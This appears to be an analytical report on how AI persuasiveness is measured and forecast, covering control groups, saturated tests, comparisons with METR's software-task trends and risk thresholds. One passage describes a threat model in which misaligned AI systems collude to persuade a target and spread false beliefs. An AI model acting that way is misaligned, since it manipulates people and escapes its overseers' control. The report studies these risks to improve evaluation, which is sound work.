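The choice of control group can change the measured effect even when the AI does the same thing. Suppose people start at 45 and finish at 57 after talking with a model. If a control group that chats about a neutral topic finishes at 47, the effect is 10 pp. If the control group instead reads one-sided information and finishes at 52, the effect is 5 pp. If a laboratory switched from the first control to the second, AI would appear to have become half as persuasive.

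Dividing every effect by the standard deviation puts different response scales into a common unit, but it does not correct for opinions being harder to change on familiar issues or for differences between control groups. The studies need a common reference, such as an older model that researchers retest alongside the newer ones, on the same issues and with the same control group. The trend is then the change in the gap between the older and newer models, which removes any shift that affects both equally. The older model also has to use the same prompt as before, or improved elicitation will be mistaken for improvement in the model.

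### Will AI become superhuman at persuasion soon?

Part of this disagreement is about the word "superhuman". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes the expert-persuader study's conclusion that AI is "a more capable conversational persuader than the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans" the researchers could recruit. If "superhuman" means only being more persuasive in conversation than those recruits, AI is already superhuman.

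Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, sets a much higher threshold. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than the best people in history on several important dimensions, for instance better than Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. It would not need to hypnotise anyone or find a secret phrase that overrides human judgement. Linch ranks current systems between experts and the best humans in laboratory tests, but much lower in the real world.

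#### The case for expecting it

Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to exceed peak human ability in the near future. The experiments at least support the idea that persuasion can improve beyond the level of the best people. General-purpose models have already outperformed coached elite debaters in typed conversation, and the gains from reward models suggest that a well-funded developer who trained a model to persuade could go further.

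AI also has advantages that a short conversation hardly uses. It can remember everything a person has told it, speak with millions of people at once and test which approaches work. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that models could work together on a target. But that argument deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers struggle to control their models, the models collude and nobody takes precautions, so it doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

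Linch argues that an AI only as persuasive as a great politician could do catastrophic damage by spreading false beliefs at a critical time, or by locking in preferences that people would have rejected on reflection. If that is right, a risk threshold set at "superhuman" persuasion is too high. An AI that only matched a great orator could still hold far more conversations than the orator, because a million copies of it could run at once.

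#### The case for limits or slow progress

One reason for doubt comes from theories that human psychology sets hard limits on persuasion. People discount sources that want something from them, and their friends, interests and loyalties pull their opinions back after a conversation ends. The fading found in follow-up surveys is consistent with these theories. Limits surely exist, but none of the experiments has located one that would hold across formats.

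A different argument, from evolution, has some merit. Persuading others affected our ancestors' survival and status far more than proving theorems did, so human brains may already be close to the limit of what is possible at persuasion but far from it at mathematics. The same pressures would also have made people good at resisting persuasion. But humans speak only 150 words a minute and have one lifetime of experience. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to match their length and pace, which suggests that it could win by escaping human constraints, even if it never got better at choosing words.

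I find the lack of good feedback a stronger reason to expect slow progress.

Finding out whether an argument worked takes several minutes of a person's time and a reliable question afterwards, whereas a program can check computer code in seconds. The reward model in the 2025 experiments needed more than 56,000 conversations for a gain of a few points. Companies with popular assistants have far more conversations, but they rarely learn whether the user's beliefs changed. They do learn whether someone bought a product or renewed a subscription, so commercial persuasion may improve before political persuasion.

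Linch also sees evidence in the labour market that AI is not yet very strong at persuasion. People in persuasion-heavy jobs seem to use language models about as much as other office workers, and much less than software engineers. If AI were already as good as professionals at much of that work, one would expect faster adoption. But adoption can lag behind ability, and a salesperson's value often lies in relationships that a chatbot cannot quickly take over.

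After new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated research. This does not mean that it will arrive later than previously expected, because automated researchers could work on persuasion too. A forecast based on today's rate of progress would then give too late a date.

The flat curves are evidence that making a general-purpose model larger will not, on its own, make its short texts much more persuasive. They contribute little to this debate because Linch is concerned with sustained relationships, deception and influence over groups, for which no scaling curve exists.

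### Software tasks as a comparison

Progress on software looks very different. At the doubling rate METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, grows tenfold in a year.

Part of the contrast comes from the unit of measurement. METR can add longer tasks when models master the short ones, but an attitude scale stops at 100. Suppose researchers had used only one-hour tasks, and each doubling of the length a model can handle raised its log-odds of success by 1. As that length grew from 1 hour to 32, the success rate would go from 50% to 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99%, so steady progress would look like a plateau.

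Persuasion researchers could look for a similarly open-ended unit, such as the size of the request that half of people agree to. In the charity experiment, participants could give at most their £1 bonus. With larger bonuses, researchers could test whether a newer model persuades half of participants to give £5 when an older one persuaded half to give only £2. The scale would still end at the largest bonus the researchers could afford, and people may be more willing to give away money they have just received.

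A better unit would not guarantee a steep curve, because general ability may only partly carry over to persuasion. General ability should help where persuasion depends on knowing the facts, following an objection and finding the best reply. Among models with the same post-training, more compute made conversations more persuasive. General ability should help less where the result depends on whether people trust the speaker or are willing to listen. Grok 4 did well on a test of expert knowledge but poorly at persuasion, so a model's general ranking may not predict how persuasive it is.

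METR's result therefore gives forecasters a reason to doubt that persuasion has plateaued, but it doesn't measure how fast persuasive skill is growing. If a persuasion score stays the same while models improve enormously at nearly everything else, forecasters have reason to suspect the test before concluding that the skill has stopped growing.

### Using a test that may be saturated

Developers should report the range over which a test has worked, meaning the lowest and highest effects any condition has produced, and the smallest gap between models that the sample could detect. In the expert-persuader study, for example, effects ranged from 4.7 pp for ordinary workers to about 14 pp for AI. The test can therefore register an effect of 14 pp, but nobody knows whether it can register 20 pp, so a result of 13 pp would be weak evidence that a model falls below a 20 pp threshold.

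Researchers can check whether a test has reached its ceiling by including a condition that ought to score higher than the model they are assessing, such as the same model with more time or with a reward model choosing its replies. If the stronger condition scores no higher, either the extra help didn't work or the test can't register higher scores. Changing one part of the test at a time can then help to find out which.

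Forecasts should specify a format, with separate curves for written messages, single conversations, repeated contact and speech. They should also state the probability of a change in format separately. If a forecaster gives the new format in the earlier example a 30% chance, the average forecast after a hundredfold increase is 15.0 pp, which matches neither outcome. Reporting a 70% chance of about 13 pp and a 30% chance of about 19 pp is more useful.

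A risk threshold needs a third result, "inconclusive", besides "below" and "above". A developer should count a model as below the threshold only if the whole margin of error lies below it and some experimental condition has shown that the test can register a score above it. If the threshold is 15 percentage points, an estimate of 13 with a margin of error of 2.5 fails the first requirement, because the true effect could be 15.5.

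OpenAI already applies a similar principle to other risks. It says in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. If OpenAI did both for persuasion, a plateau would not count as proof of safety.

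The obvious drawback is false alarms. Persuasion tests are noisy, and a developer who applied expensive safeguards after every unclear result would soon stop running the tests. The first response can be something cheaper, such as a larger sample, a different format or closer monitoring after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July meeting of the Code's signatories at which the European Commission's AI Office discussed using real-world usage data to complement pre-release tests. Such data could reveal a change in reach or format that no laboratory had tried.

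Developers should also retest after any substantial change in post-training, memory or medium, even if general benchmark scores stay the same. If the new version scores the same as the old one on a test that has never produced a score above the threshold, the developer still does not know whether the model exceeds the threshold.
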